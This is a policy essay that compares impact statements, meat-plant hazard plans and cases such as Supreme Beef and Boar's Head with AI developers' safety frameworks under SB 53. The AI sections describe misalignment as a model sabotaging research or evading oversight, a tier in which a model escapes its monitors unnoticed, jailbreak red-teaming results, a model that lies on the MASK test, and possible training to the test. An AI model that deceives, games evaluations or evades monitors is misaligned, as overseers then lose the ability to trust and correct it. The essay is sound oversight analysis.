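The audits suggest that lawmakers should not expect precise writing unless they require it. The people who wrote impact statements had expert staff, plenty of space and critics ready to sue, yet three-quarters of their forecasts contained no number. Developers writing AI frameworks under SB 53 have even more reason to be vague.

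Promises of action also seem a better basis for a plan than forecasts of safety. "We expect the risk to remain low" is hard to check, like the sentence about school capacity. A limit like the one on blasting, with a named person to measure it, would be much easier to check. Food producers already work with measurable limits of this kind.

AI laws could also adopt the practice of inviting comment before a decision, though none of the three state AI laws requires it. A legislature could make a developer publish a draft risk report a month before releasing a model and answer serious criticisms in writing. The developer would object to the delay and would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, but critics would have a chance to influence the release.

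NEPA and SB 53 divide responsibility very differently. When a mining company wants a permit, a federal agency is responsible for the statement and decides whether the mine goes ahead, so the company must satisfy someone outside its own management. An AI developer assesses its own model, decides by itself to release it, and earns the revenue. If NEPA's benefits come mostly from outsiders putting pressure on a public agency, SB 53 lacks much of that mechanism. On the other hand, the court in the railway case deferred to a government agency, and a company accused of breaking its own framework has no obvious claim to the same deference, though who could bring such a case is a separate question.

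Catastrophic risk is also much harder to audit than the oxygen level in a reservoir, which the Corps of Engineers measured about once a month at one of the dams in Culhane's study. A developer that says its model is very unlikely to cause a disaster will probably look right for years, whether it was careful or lucky. Auditors would need forecasts about things that happen more often. Before training a model, for instance, a developer could predict its score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, or how many hours skilled attackers would need to get past its safeguards. An auditor could check these forecasts within months, while Culhane's team wanted five years of results after each project before judging a forecast.

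## Whether measurable limits change practice: hazard analysis plans for food

Meat and poultry plants in the United States work every day to measured limits like the one on blasting near Boston, and government inspectors compare the numbers in the plants' hazard analysis plans with what happens on site. Measurable limits should therefore be at least as likely to make practice follow the plan here as anywhere else.

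### A batch of roast beef

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), inspects these plants. FSIS (2022) explained in a webinar that it used to tell them step by step how to cook and cool products linked to outbreaks, such as roast beef. It dropped those rules when it moved to hazard plans and now offers guidance instead. The guidance includes a model plan for roast beef, which the agency updated in April 2022, according to Food Safety Magazine's *New FSIS HACCP Model for Fully Cooked, Not Shelf Stable Roast Beef* (2022).

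Suppose a plant roasts joints of beef in a large oven, chills them and sells them to delicatessens. Its plan needs seven parts. The entries below are illustrative, except for the cooking limit, which is one of several combinations of time and temperature in the FSIS (2021) cooking guideline.

| Part of the plan | What the plant writes | What could later contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Salmonella on the raw beef could survive cooking | A laboratory finds a hazard that the written analysis dismissed |
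| Critical control point | The oven | Salmonella turns up in beef that went through the oven as planned |
| Critical limit | The centre of each joint stays at 145°F or more for at least four minutes | The studies on file used much smaller joints |
| Monitoring | An employee reads a probe in the thickest joint of every batch | A batch has no reading, or an inspector's thermometer gives a lower one |
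| Corrective action | Hold the batch, recook or destroy it, and repair the cause | The shipping log has the batch leaving that afternoon |
| Record-keeping | The employee writes down the temperature, the time and their initials | The oven's automatic recorder has a different temperature for that time |
| Verification | A supervisor tests the probe each morning and reviews the day's records | The calibration log has the probe reading three degrees too high |

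The federal regulations in the eCFR's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* define a critical control point as a step at which a plant can prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Coglianese and Lazer explain that plants choose their own limits and can start using a plan before FSIS has approved it. But the regulations require those limits to be strict enough to meet any target or performance standard that FSIS has set for the product. SB 53 sets no such minimum for an AI developer's thresholds.

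Suppose one batch reaches only 141°F. The employee must write down 141, because the regulations require the actual value, not just a tick in a box. The plant must then find and remove the cause, get the oven back under control, take steps to prevent a recurrence, and keep unsafe meat off the market. It must also review the batch's records before shipping it. If the employee forgot the nine o'clock reading and nobody at the plant noticed, an inspector who finds the gap writes a noncompliance record, the agency's formal note of a violation.

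Inspectors can check the plant's readings themselves. *HACCP for Raw Processes* (2008), a training text for inspectors of raw meat, tells them to measure a product's temperature and compare the result with what the employee has just written. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 417.5 Records* (2012) also requires the plant to record how it calibrates its instruments and everything it did after a missed limit. For cooked meat, FSIS's *Compliance Guidelines For Meeting Lethality Performance Standards* (1999) covers how accurate recording devices should be and says plants should show inspectors the data on request.

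A dishonest employee could still invent a week of temperatures, much as the Australian miners filled in a week of safety cards at home. But unlike the cards, which could not be checked against anything, the invented temperatures would have to match the oven's recorder, the calibration log and any readings an inspector took that week.

### Joining the plan to a test result

The law had long required USDA inspectors in meat plants, where they examined carcasses by sight and smell. This method, which critics called "poke and sniff", could not detect bacteria. Coglianese and Lazer cite a government estimate that unsafe food was linked to 76 million illnesses and about 5,000 deaths a year in the United States.

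In 1996 FSIS required every meat and poultry plant to adopt a hazard analysis plan. It kept its inspectors in the plants and began testing finished raw meat for Salmonella to check whether the plans worked. It set a limit for each product based on how common Salmonella was nationally. For ground beef, no more than 7.5% of samples could test positive.

As Judge Patrick Higginbotham (2001) explained in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*, a plant that failed three consecutive series of tests had by definition failed to maintain an adequate plan, and FSIS would suspend inspection. Plants can't legally sell meat that USDA has not inspected and passed, so a suspension closes the business. A plant could therefore have perfect paperwork and still lose its right to operate because its beef was too contaminated. This was the kind of legal safety standard that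 supporters of SB 1047 wanted, expressed as a number.

### Supreme Beef

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, adopted its plan in June 1998. FSIS began testing that November and found Salmonella in 47% of samples. The company described the measures it had taken in response and asked for time before the next round. In the second round, 20.8% of samples tested positive.

The company appealed because its own tests on parallel samples had found a rate of 7.5%, exactly the pass mark, but FSIS rejected the appeal. Even with an agreed bacterium and limit, the two sides got very different results, and anyone who saw only the company's figures would have thought it had passed.

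FSIS then granted another delay because it believed the company had committed to installing a supply of very hot water on its cutting lines. It withdrew the delay when it learned that the company was only considering the installation. Five weeks into the third round, FSIS warned that the plant would fail again. Supreme Beef promised to reach 7.5% within 180 days but did not explain how. The company sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave.

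In December 2001 a federal appeals court ruled for Supreme Beef. The statute lets USDA act against meat from a plant where insanitary conditions may have "rendered" it harmful. Judge Higginbotham reasoned that "rendered" implies a change for the worse inside the plant. Supreme Beef argued that the trimmings it bought were already contaminated, and USDA did not dispute this. Because FSIS tested only the finished beef, it could not tell how much of the Salmonella had come in with the trimmings.

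Testing the meat on arrival as well would not have made the rule lawful. The court also held that spreading Salmonella from one piece of raw beef to another did not make the beef legally harmful, since ordinary cooking kills the bacteria. USDA had never asserted that meat with Salmonella was more likely to contain the pathogens that do make raw beef illegal to sell.

The ruling ended USDA's authority to close plants for exceeding the Salmonella standard, according to CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001). Plants still had to write and follow their plans, and inspectors could still act on dirty conditions. But a plant that followed its plan could now produce heavily contaminated raw beef without facing closure for that reason alone. The lesson for AI is mostly for legislators, since an agency that wants to judge safety plans by test results needs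 a statute that clearly allows it. New York's new AI office could face a similar legal challenge if it writes rules that go well beyond the RAISE Act.

### Whether the meat became safer

The drop from 47% to 20.8% at Supreme Beef could have happened because the plant changed its practices to meet a limit backed by a penalty, or because the company happened to buy cleaner trimmings that spring. Results from a single plant can't distinguish between these explanations.

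Comparing the whole industry before and after 1996 has a similar problem, because the rule introduced hazard plans, written sanitation procedures, compulsory E. coli testing and the government's Salmonella tests together. A later fall in contamination could be due largely to cleaner equipment rather than to critical limits. Illness figures reflect the plans even less directly, because people also catch Salmonella from eggs and vegetables, and careful cooking at home can prevent illness from a badly run plant's contaminated products.

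USDA claims success for a later, narrower rule on *Listeria monocytogenes* in meat that people eat without further cooking. The bacterium kills about 260 people a year in the United States. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) credits the rule and related work with "significant declines" in detections over two decades. But the review offers no comparison with foods outside the rule, and FSIS acknowledges that testing technology, eating habits and the structure of the industry all changed over the same period. Bennear's study of pollution planning did have a comparison group, plants in other states.

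Detections are also a poor guide to conditions in a particular plant. FSIS took about 15,000 routine samples of ready-to-eat meat in the 2023 fiscal year, and 0.187% of them, or roughly 28, contained the bacterium. When positives are that rare, a plant with a serious problem can pass month after month, as one in Virginia did.

### Boar's Head

In 2024, liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, caused a listeria outbreak that infected 61 people in 19 states. Their median age was 78. Sixty were hospitalized and ten died.

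Cooking limits like the one for roast beef could not have prevented this on their own. The plant's deli meats were exposed after cooking until workers packaged them, and the bacterium can grow at temperatures as low as 34°F. Plants can treat the meat again after cooking, add something that slows the bacterium's growth, or do both. The rules also allow them to rely on cleanliness alone, as Jarratt did. So at the stage where its customers were most at risk, the plant depended on cleanliness, which inspectors judged largely by looking.

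In autumn 2022, FSIS assessed the plant in depth and recorded several problems (FSIS, 2024). The plant's listeria testing plan omitted some surfaces that touched food. Inspectors found meat residue on equipment that staff had already checked and released for use, as well as flaking rust, leaking pipes and holes in the walls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that inspectors had seen food residue on the floor of the liverwurst room and live beetles in a hallway.

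The assessment ended with "No follow up visit is necessary", as quoted by food-safety lawyer Bill Marler in *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?* A New York Times report quoted in Food Safety News' *WTF?* (2024) said the problems could have led to a pause in production, but the plant kept running.

Inspectors kept finding the same kinds of fault. Between January and July 2024 they wrote 35 noncompliance records, nine of them for meat residue found before a shift began. Others described black mold, flies in vats of pickling solution and water dripping from a patched ceiling. Inspectors wrote 69 records in the year to August 2024, according to Meat+Poultry's *USDA reports Boar’s Head plant with ‘inadequate sanitation practices’* (2025). Senator Richard Blumenthal (2024) cited that number when he asked USDA's inspector general to investigate the department's handling of the plant.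 FSIS had taken no enforcement action at Jarratt in the six months before the outbreak investigation reached the plant.

### Why nobody acted on the records

FSIS had an early-warning system that calculated how often a plant broke the rules most closely connected with public health, and flagged the plant if the rate exceeded 2.49%. Jarratt's rate for April to June 2024 was 1.47%, below the threshold. Because the measure was a rate, each routine check the plant passed lowered it, which helped to offset the mornings when there was residue on the equipment.

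Inspectors also handled each violation separately and closed it once the plant had cleaned up. In its 2025 review, FSIS concluded that the records showed "a pattern of conditions" that raised the risk of contamination, and that inspectors needed better training and tools to recognise such patterns.

The laboratory results were misleadingly reassuring. The law bars plants from selling ready-to-eat meat with any detectable amount of this bacterium. FSIS tested Jarratt's products every month, the highest frequency in its routine programme, and found none. In late July, when investigators already suspected the plant, they took 81 samples there and only one was positive. It came from a pallet jack, a trolley that had been moving between the raw and ready-to-eat areas.

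The plant's own files may have held better evidence. Boar's Head tested surfaces for the whole Listeria family, most of which is harmless but thrives in the same places as the dangerous species. When a surface tested positive, staff cleaned and retested it without finding out which species was there. The public copy of the FSIS evaluation redacts the plant's results under a legal exemption for confidential business information. Inspectors are entitled to examine a plant's records, but plants did not have to send such results to FSIS routinely, and the agency is now considering whether to require this.

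The government moved quickly once a laboratory found the bacterium in the product. On 25 July Maryland confirmed a positive result from an unopened package of liverwurst. FSIS stopped the liverwurst line that day and the whole plant four days later. Boar's Head recalled more than seven million pounds of meat and in September announced that it would close the Jarratt plant indefinitely.

The Supreme Beef ruling does not excuse the earlier delay. It restricted what USDA could do about bacteria arriving in raw meat, but not its power to act on insanitary conditions inside a plant. Inspectors had been describing such conditions at Jarratt since 2022.

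Outsiders missed the main danger in BP's oil-spill plan and the Nimrod safety case, but those who regularly visited Jarratt recorded its problems accurately and in detail. The plan was verifiable in every respect except that breaking it had no serious consequence until people were dying. The 1996 rule's three-failure clause had forced a decision after a fixed number of bad results, but apparently nothing comparable applied to the sanitation violations. California's emergency office could have the same problem with AI developers' quarterly risk summaries if nobody has decided in advance what kind of summary requires a response.

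One outbreak among about 2,600 ready-to-eat plants can't show how often inspectors' warnings go unheeded, and Jarratt is famous because ten people died. But Aleccia (2025) reported in *USDA inspectors found insects, slime and 'general filth' at Boar's Head plants* that inspectors had also documented unsanitary conditions at several other Boar's Head plants.

The outbreak changed practice more than the 69 violations had. Inspectors now check every ready-to-eat plant weekly for conditions that favour listeria, and supervisors must return in person when an assessment finds a systemic problem. Boar's Head says it now uses pasteurisation and, in some products, ingredients that inhibit bacteria, rather than relying on cleanliness alone. Food Safety Magazine reported that when Jarratt reopened, federal inspectors replaced the state employees who had worked there on FSIS's behalf, with 90 days of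 closer monitoring. USDA is also extending its testing to the shops that slice the meat (Beach, *USDA to expand testing at deli counters*, October 2026).

The public has had to wait for much of the record. Beach (2026) reported in *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak* that more inspection documents emerged in June 2026, almost two years after the recall. A month later, Marler (2026) wrote in *I asked USDA where the Boar's Head criminal investigation stands* that the department had sent him 78 pages that did not answer the question.

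### Whether AI has anything to measure

Food regulators know much more about their hazards than AI regulators do. Scientists can put a known quantity of Salmonella into beef, heat it and count the survivors, so the cooking limit follows from an experiment that anyone can repeat. Nobody can run an equivalent experiment to set a limit on an AI model's score on a test of biological knowledge. A higher score is presumably more worrying, but nobody knows how to convert it into the chance that somebody builds a weapon. AI developers may also face hazards that nobody has thought to test for, whereas meat plants mostly face bacteria that scientists have studied for decades.

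An AI developer also loses far more than a food plant does by missing a limit. A plant that undercooks a batch loses some beef and cooks another batch the same day. A developer might have to hold back a model, which gives it a much stronger reason to dispute the measurement.

This is a serious objection to copying food law's thresholds for AI, but a weaker one to copying how food plants monitor their safeguards, because some AI safeguards can already be measured. A developer can count the people and automated systems able to copy its model weights, and track how long former employees keep their access. It can calculate what share of its models' actions inside the company a monitoring system screens, and run drills to time how quickly someone shuts a model down after an alarm. Computers log most of this automatically, and an outsider could test the logs by trying to open a restricted file,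 much as a food inspector checks temperature records with a thermometer. Measuring safeguards leaves open how a company would write such limits into its published commitments, and whether a private auditor paid by the company, as food producers' auditors are, would report a bad result.

Measurements like these would show whether a safeguard was operating, but not whether it was good enough to prevent a catastrophe. Companies could also meet the limits that are easy to measure while the danger lay elsewhere, as it did at Jarratt, where the meat was at risk after it left the heat. The choice of denominator would also need care, because a developer could monitor 99% of its models' activity and still miss the research in which a model has the most freedom.

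FSIS's response to the outbreak suggests a way to deal with hazards that are rarely detected. It now tests for all Listeria species because the harmless ones are found more often and indicate that the dangerous one could live in the same place. An AI developer could similarly count how often its models try to use files or passwords they were not given, even when no harm follows. But it would first have to establish that such attempts are related to the dangers in its plan. USDA never showed such a link between Salmonella and the pathogens it was allowed to ban from raw beef, which is partly why it lost the Supreme Beef case.

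## Whether AI companies' published commitments can be shown to be broken

People outside an AI company mostly have to compare the documents it publishes, whereas a meat inspector can measure the temperature of the beef directly. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made such comparisons twice in 2026 and both times accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. OpenAI denied both accusations, and the two sides disagreed more about what it had promised than about what it had done.

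### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" in cybersecurity. That rating is for models that could remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was not certain that the model could do this, but chose the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

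The complaint relied on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, because OpenAI had not yet published a separate framework for the California law. A table in the framework lists the danger and the required safeguards for each rating. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the table requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or evading oversight.

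The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

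The framework's wording favours the Midas Project's reading, though OpenAI's isn't absurd. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in the column that explains the danger, but doesn't make it a condition in the column of required safeguards. A separate table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" when a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. OpenAI could argue that this entry would be unnecessary if a High cyber rating were enough to require those safeguards, but the entry would still matter for a model rated High only in biology.

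OpenAI had come close to admitting that it lacked the safeguards the framework may have required. It was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and it wrote in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The case therefore depended almost entirely on the autonomy condition.

Outsiders could not check that condition, because OpenAI had neither a robust test for long-range autonomy nor a threshold for it. The company instead used substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The published evidence was mixed. US government testers had seen the model make new findings after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks.

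OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two cases. It rated the model High for cyber because it could not rule out the ability, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. Both choices may be defensible, but a company that can make them after seeing the results has a lot of freedom. A framework could reduce that freedom by stating in advance how to treat inconclusive results.

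### GPT-6 Astra and the missing tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For most of these it describes three tiers of capability. For loss of control, for example, a Tier 3 model can work alone for long periods, outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, and evade human control without its monitors reliably noticing.

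In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not assigned tiers to the models it had released since then. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), these were a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

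The framework's wording weakens the complaint. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it never expressly promised to publish a model's tier. It may have assigned tiers privately, though probably not for harmful manipulation, because the framework defines no tiers for that risk. The framework also doesn't list different safeguards for each tier, although Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to them.

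Readers could mostly work out the missing tier for two of the risks. The description of Tier 3 for cyber offence almost exactly repeats that of "Critical", the highest cyber rating in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, so Astra presumably belonged in Tier 3. The biological tiers match the older ratings about as closely.

The complaint is strongest on loss of control, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category with that name. Either OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the framework, in which case SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the result, or it apparently skipped an assessment that the framework describes.

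OpenAI could reply that its published tests for self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research) were part of that assessment. The newer framework lists self-improvement among the causes of loss of control, and describes the other parts of those tiers as "exploratory". The argument is reasonable, but readers should not have to guess which tests count towards which legal duty.

### When the legal document and the working document differ

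OpenAI's two documents differ in ways that matter to anyone checking the company's conduct, though there are respectable reasons for having both. OpenAI needed a public text that would satisfy both California and the European Union, and its website described the newer framework as applying "relevant parts" of its wider approach to specific legal obligations.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
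|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own working policy | Framework designated under SB 53 |
| Harm it is meant to prevent | Thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Ratings | High and Critical | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 |
| Loss of control | Partly covered, through self-improvement and several abilities still under research | A separate category |
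| What follows from the top cyber rating | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Nothing specific to the tier; no release while the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels |

SB 53 and the Preparedness Framework set different thresholds for harm, so passing one assessment does not guarantee passing the other. A model might be able to help someone kill a hundred people, which would count under SB 53, without posing the larger danger that the Preparedness Framework is designed to catch. The same tests may detect both, since the two documents describe many of the same capabilities, but OpenAI would need to explain this overlap to anyone using the older ratings as evidence of compliance with the law.

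The promise to halt is probably the most demanding in either document, but it appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has not designated as its legal framework. An attorney general could argue that the promise is binding anyway, because the Preparedness Framework also sets out protocols for managing catastrophic risk and OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe" its practices. OpenAI could answer that it clearly told the public which document was its framework under the act. Until a court or the Legislature settles this, it is unclear whether breaking the promise would be illegal.

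In July, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to meet the Critical standard, and asked whether the company disputed this. By September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical. It described its precautions, including automated monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt risky activity, even during training. These precautions may be good, but someone who checked only the legal document would find no promise to compare them with.

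Anthropic also has two documents: its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published for SB 53. Anthropic wrote that much of the compliance framework grew out of practices it had followed for years. But Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, describes the framework as significantly thinner than the policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk tiers.

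Supporters of stretch goals might welcome this arrangement, because a company can aim high in its voluntary policy without risking a fine if it falls short. But outsiders may mistake the ambitious document for the binding one. Companies could reduce this confusion with little effort by publishing each model's rating on both scales and marking which promises in the voluntary policy they accept as legally binding.

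### Precise and vague commitments

Some commitments are much easier to check than others, even within one company's framework. The table compares four commitments from three developers. It relies on Gallagher's account for those of xAI and Google.

| Company | Commitment | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Not to deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | A released model with a score above 50% |
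| OpenAI | To publish material updates to its legal framework, with reasons, within 30 days | The dates of the update and its publication |
| Google | To evaluate a model again after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Hard to say, because people can disagree about "meaningful" and "material" |
| OpenAI | To implement "appropriate safety mitigations" | Perhaps a dangerous model released with no safeguards at all |

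xAI published its limit in August 2025. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act on their own, as coding models often do. The number made the conflict obvious within days, although xAI could still dispute which models it covered. A precise commitment needs an equally precise scope.

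Google's wording made a violation much harder to show. In February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had carried out further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, which made Gallagher suspect that the updated Deep Think had been running on that newer model.

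Most people would call a gap of that size material, although some of it may come from the Deep Think mode rather than the update. A higher reasoning score does not necessarily make a model more dangerous, and Google says it did the evaluation it had promised. If Google had promised to publish a new risk evaluation whenever a named score rose by ten points, the Midas Project would not have needed to ask what "material" meant.

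OpenAI's legal framework shows that precise commitments tend to come from specific legal requirements. Its 30-day deadline for publishing updates and its promise to reassess the framework every 12 months both repeat deadlines in SB 53. The language is looser where the Legislature asked only for a description of the company's approach. For example, the framework mentions "measurable thresholds" for cyber capabilities but gives no test scores. OpenAI also wrote that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it would not break this commitment if it consulted nobody.

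### What independent graders measure

Few readers have time to compare all these documents, so several groups grade the companies. The best-known grades are probably those in the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition in six areas, including safety frameworks, transparency and governance. Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas. The industry as a whole did very badly on existential safety, or preparation for disasters that could threaten humanity.

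These grades help compare companies' general effort, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular promise can be checked or was kept. Anthropic could deserve first place even if its legal framework is as thin as Gallagher claims, because the index covers far more than that document and a company can come first because its competitors are worse. The experts also criticised Anthropic's military work, which has little to do with its safety plan.

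A third-party review found that leading companies had backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment cited by Gallagher, counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. The report described the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain and noted that outsiders had done little to assess compliance.

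For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of making each model reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The group also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use.

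A model that withstood this test could still fail against more skilled attackers or a larger budget. Outsiders can also run such tests only on models they can access, so the method is little help with models a company keeps for internal use. Breaking a model's safeguards cheaply also doesn't prove that the company violated its framework. If the company had promised that breaking its safeguards would cost at least $10,000, breaking them for $300 would be strong evidence of a violation. The same result would carry much less legal weight if the company had promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

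### Rewriting a vague commitment

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex show why a word like "appropriate" is hard to enforce. Hired attackers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past an automated filter that blocks dangerous cyber requests. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are methods that produced prohibited help on all six sample requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts, that jailbreak succeeded about 78% of the time on a set of prohibited requests.

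To its credit, OpenAI published these results, and it concluded that they should not delay the release. It argued that the filter was only one of several defences, that the company would fix the gaps, and that users who got past the filter could still lose their accounts. The decision may have been sound, but neither "appropriate" in the newer framework nor "sufficiently minimize" in the older one specifies how many jailbreaks would have been too many.

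The following version is an illustration and not any company's policy. It replaces the promise of "appropriate safety mitigations" for one kind of risk.

> Before we release any model in Tier 2 or above for cyber offence, an outside team will spend 100 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as universal if it obtains prohibited help on at least half of 50 requests that the team has not shown us, with up to 200 attempts at each. If the team finds a universal jailbreak, we will not release the model until we have fixed the weakness and another team has spent 100 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The Head of Safety Systems is responsible for the test and will publish the result at least seven days before release. If anyone reports a universal jailbreak after release, the Head of Safety Systems will test the report within three days. If the report is correct,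 we will suspend public access to the model until we have fixed the weakness.

Under a rule like this, the institute's attack would probably have delayed GPT-5.3-Codex. People who defend computer systems also wanted the model, and they would have had to wait for it. OpenAI could object that the rule ignores its other defences, and a better draft might test all of them together. But the argument would then be about whether the test was good, and everyone could see whether the company had passed it.

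Outsiders could also detect most breaches themselves by checking whether the result was published, comparing its date with the release date, and trying attacks on the released model. They would still depend on the outside team to do the work honestly.

The numbers in the illustration are debatable, and nobody can show that 100 hours is safe while 90 is not. But a somewhat arbitrary threshold can still make violations clear, as a speed limit does. Tying safeguards to tiers is also not unusual. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework that sets out the safeguards required at each tier of risk.

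### Whether precise promises make companies promise less

The obvious objection is that a company would respond to such a rule by setting easier targets. It might promise five hours of testing instead of 100, or train its model to pass the test without making it any safer. The commitment would then be easy for the public to check but worth very little.

After the dispute over its coding model, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a MASK score of 49%, just below the limit. The company may have made the model more honest, but only enough to meet the limit. It may also have trained the model to do well on the test, or just been lucky. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and a model that lies almost half the time is not very reassuring under any of them.

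The more serious evidence comes from Anthropic, whose scaling policy used to promise a pause if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. But the company dropped the promise in February 2026, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

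The pressure Karnofsky described seems to have come mainly from the cost of pausing. A vague threshold with the same consequence would put a company under the same pressure and make it easier to give in. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is at least consistent with this. A finding that the model had long-range autonomy would have triggered expensive safeguards, and OpenAI decided the model lacked it without using a robust test or a fixed threshold. OpenAI may still have been right, but outsiders had less to examine than they would have had with a numerical threshold.

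The cases here give no sign that vague promises require more of companies in practice, as they should if precision were the main cause of weak promises. Under its broad wording, Google did not publish a new risk evaluation for the updated Deep Think, and OpenAI's "appropriate" mitigations could include almost any safeguard. However, there are only a few cases, and most come from a watchdog that looks for failures, so they can't show how often companies keep either kind of promise. A better test would compare the same companies before and after they replaced a vague commitment with a precise one.

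The risk of training to the test is easier to reduce than the risk of weak promises. Testers can keep their questions secret and change them each time, as the illustration partly does, and use more than one measure. No similar safeguard stops a company from promising only five hours. Readers would see the number and could ask why a competitor had promised 100. But SB 53 would allow the five-hour promise, so a Legislature that wanted 100 hours would have to require them.

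## Whether outside reviewers paid by a company report the truth

The example promise to hold back a model until an outside team has attacked its safeguards for 100 hours works only if the team reports what it finds. The company would choose the team, pay it and decide whether to hire it again, so the team would have a reason to be lenient. Economists studying factory pollution in India have measured how much auditors in this position misreport, and how much more honestly they report when someone else chooses and pays them.

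### What a reviewer might be asked to do

People use the word "audit" for several different jobs. One is to judge whether a safety plan is good enough, for example whether an AI company has set its danger threshold too high. For this job, the reviewer needs the unredacted plan, the evidence behind the threshold, and enough expertise to disagree with the company's scientists.

Checking whether the company followed its plan takes different evidence: test records, dated decisions, computer logs, and private conversations with the engineers. An experienced accountant could do much of this work without being able to say whether the plan made sense.

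A reviewer can also test the model directly, which takes time, computing power and access to the model, including any version the company uses only internally. The reviewer may want a copy with the safeguards switched off, because otherwise it's hard to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are blocking it.

Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others. A model can withstand every attack in a test even if the company skipped half the steps it promised. A law that requires "an audit" may therefore require much less than readers assume.

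### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system's formal safeguards looked strong. Each audit team needed four people with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike it off for filing false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the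 study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

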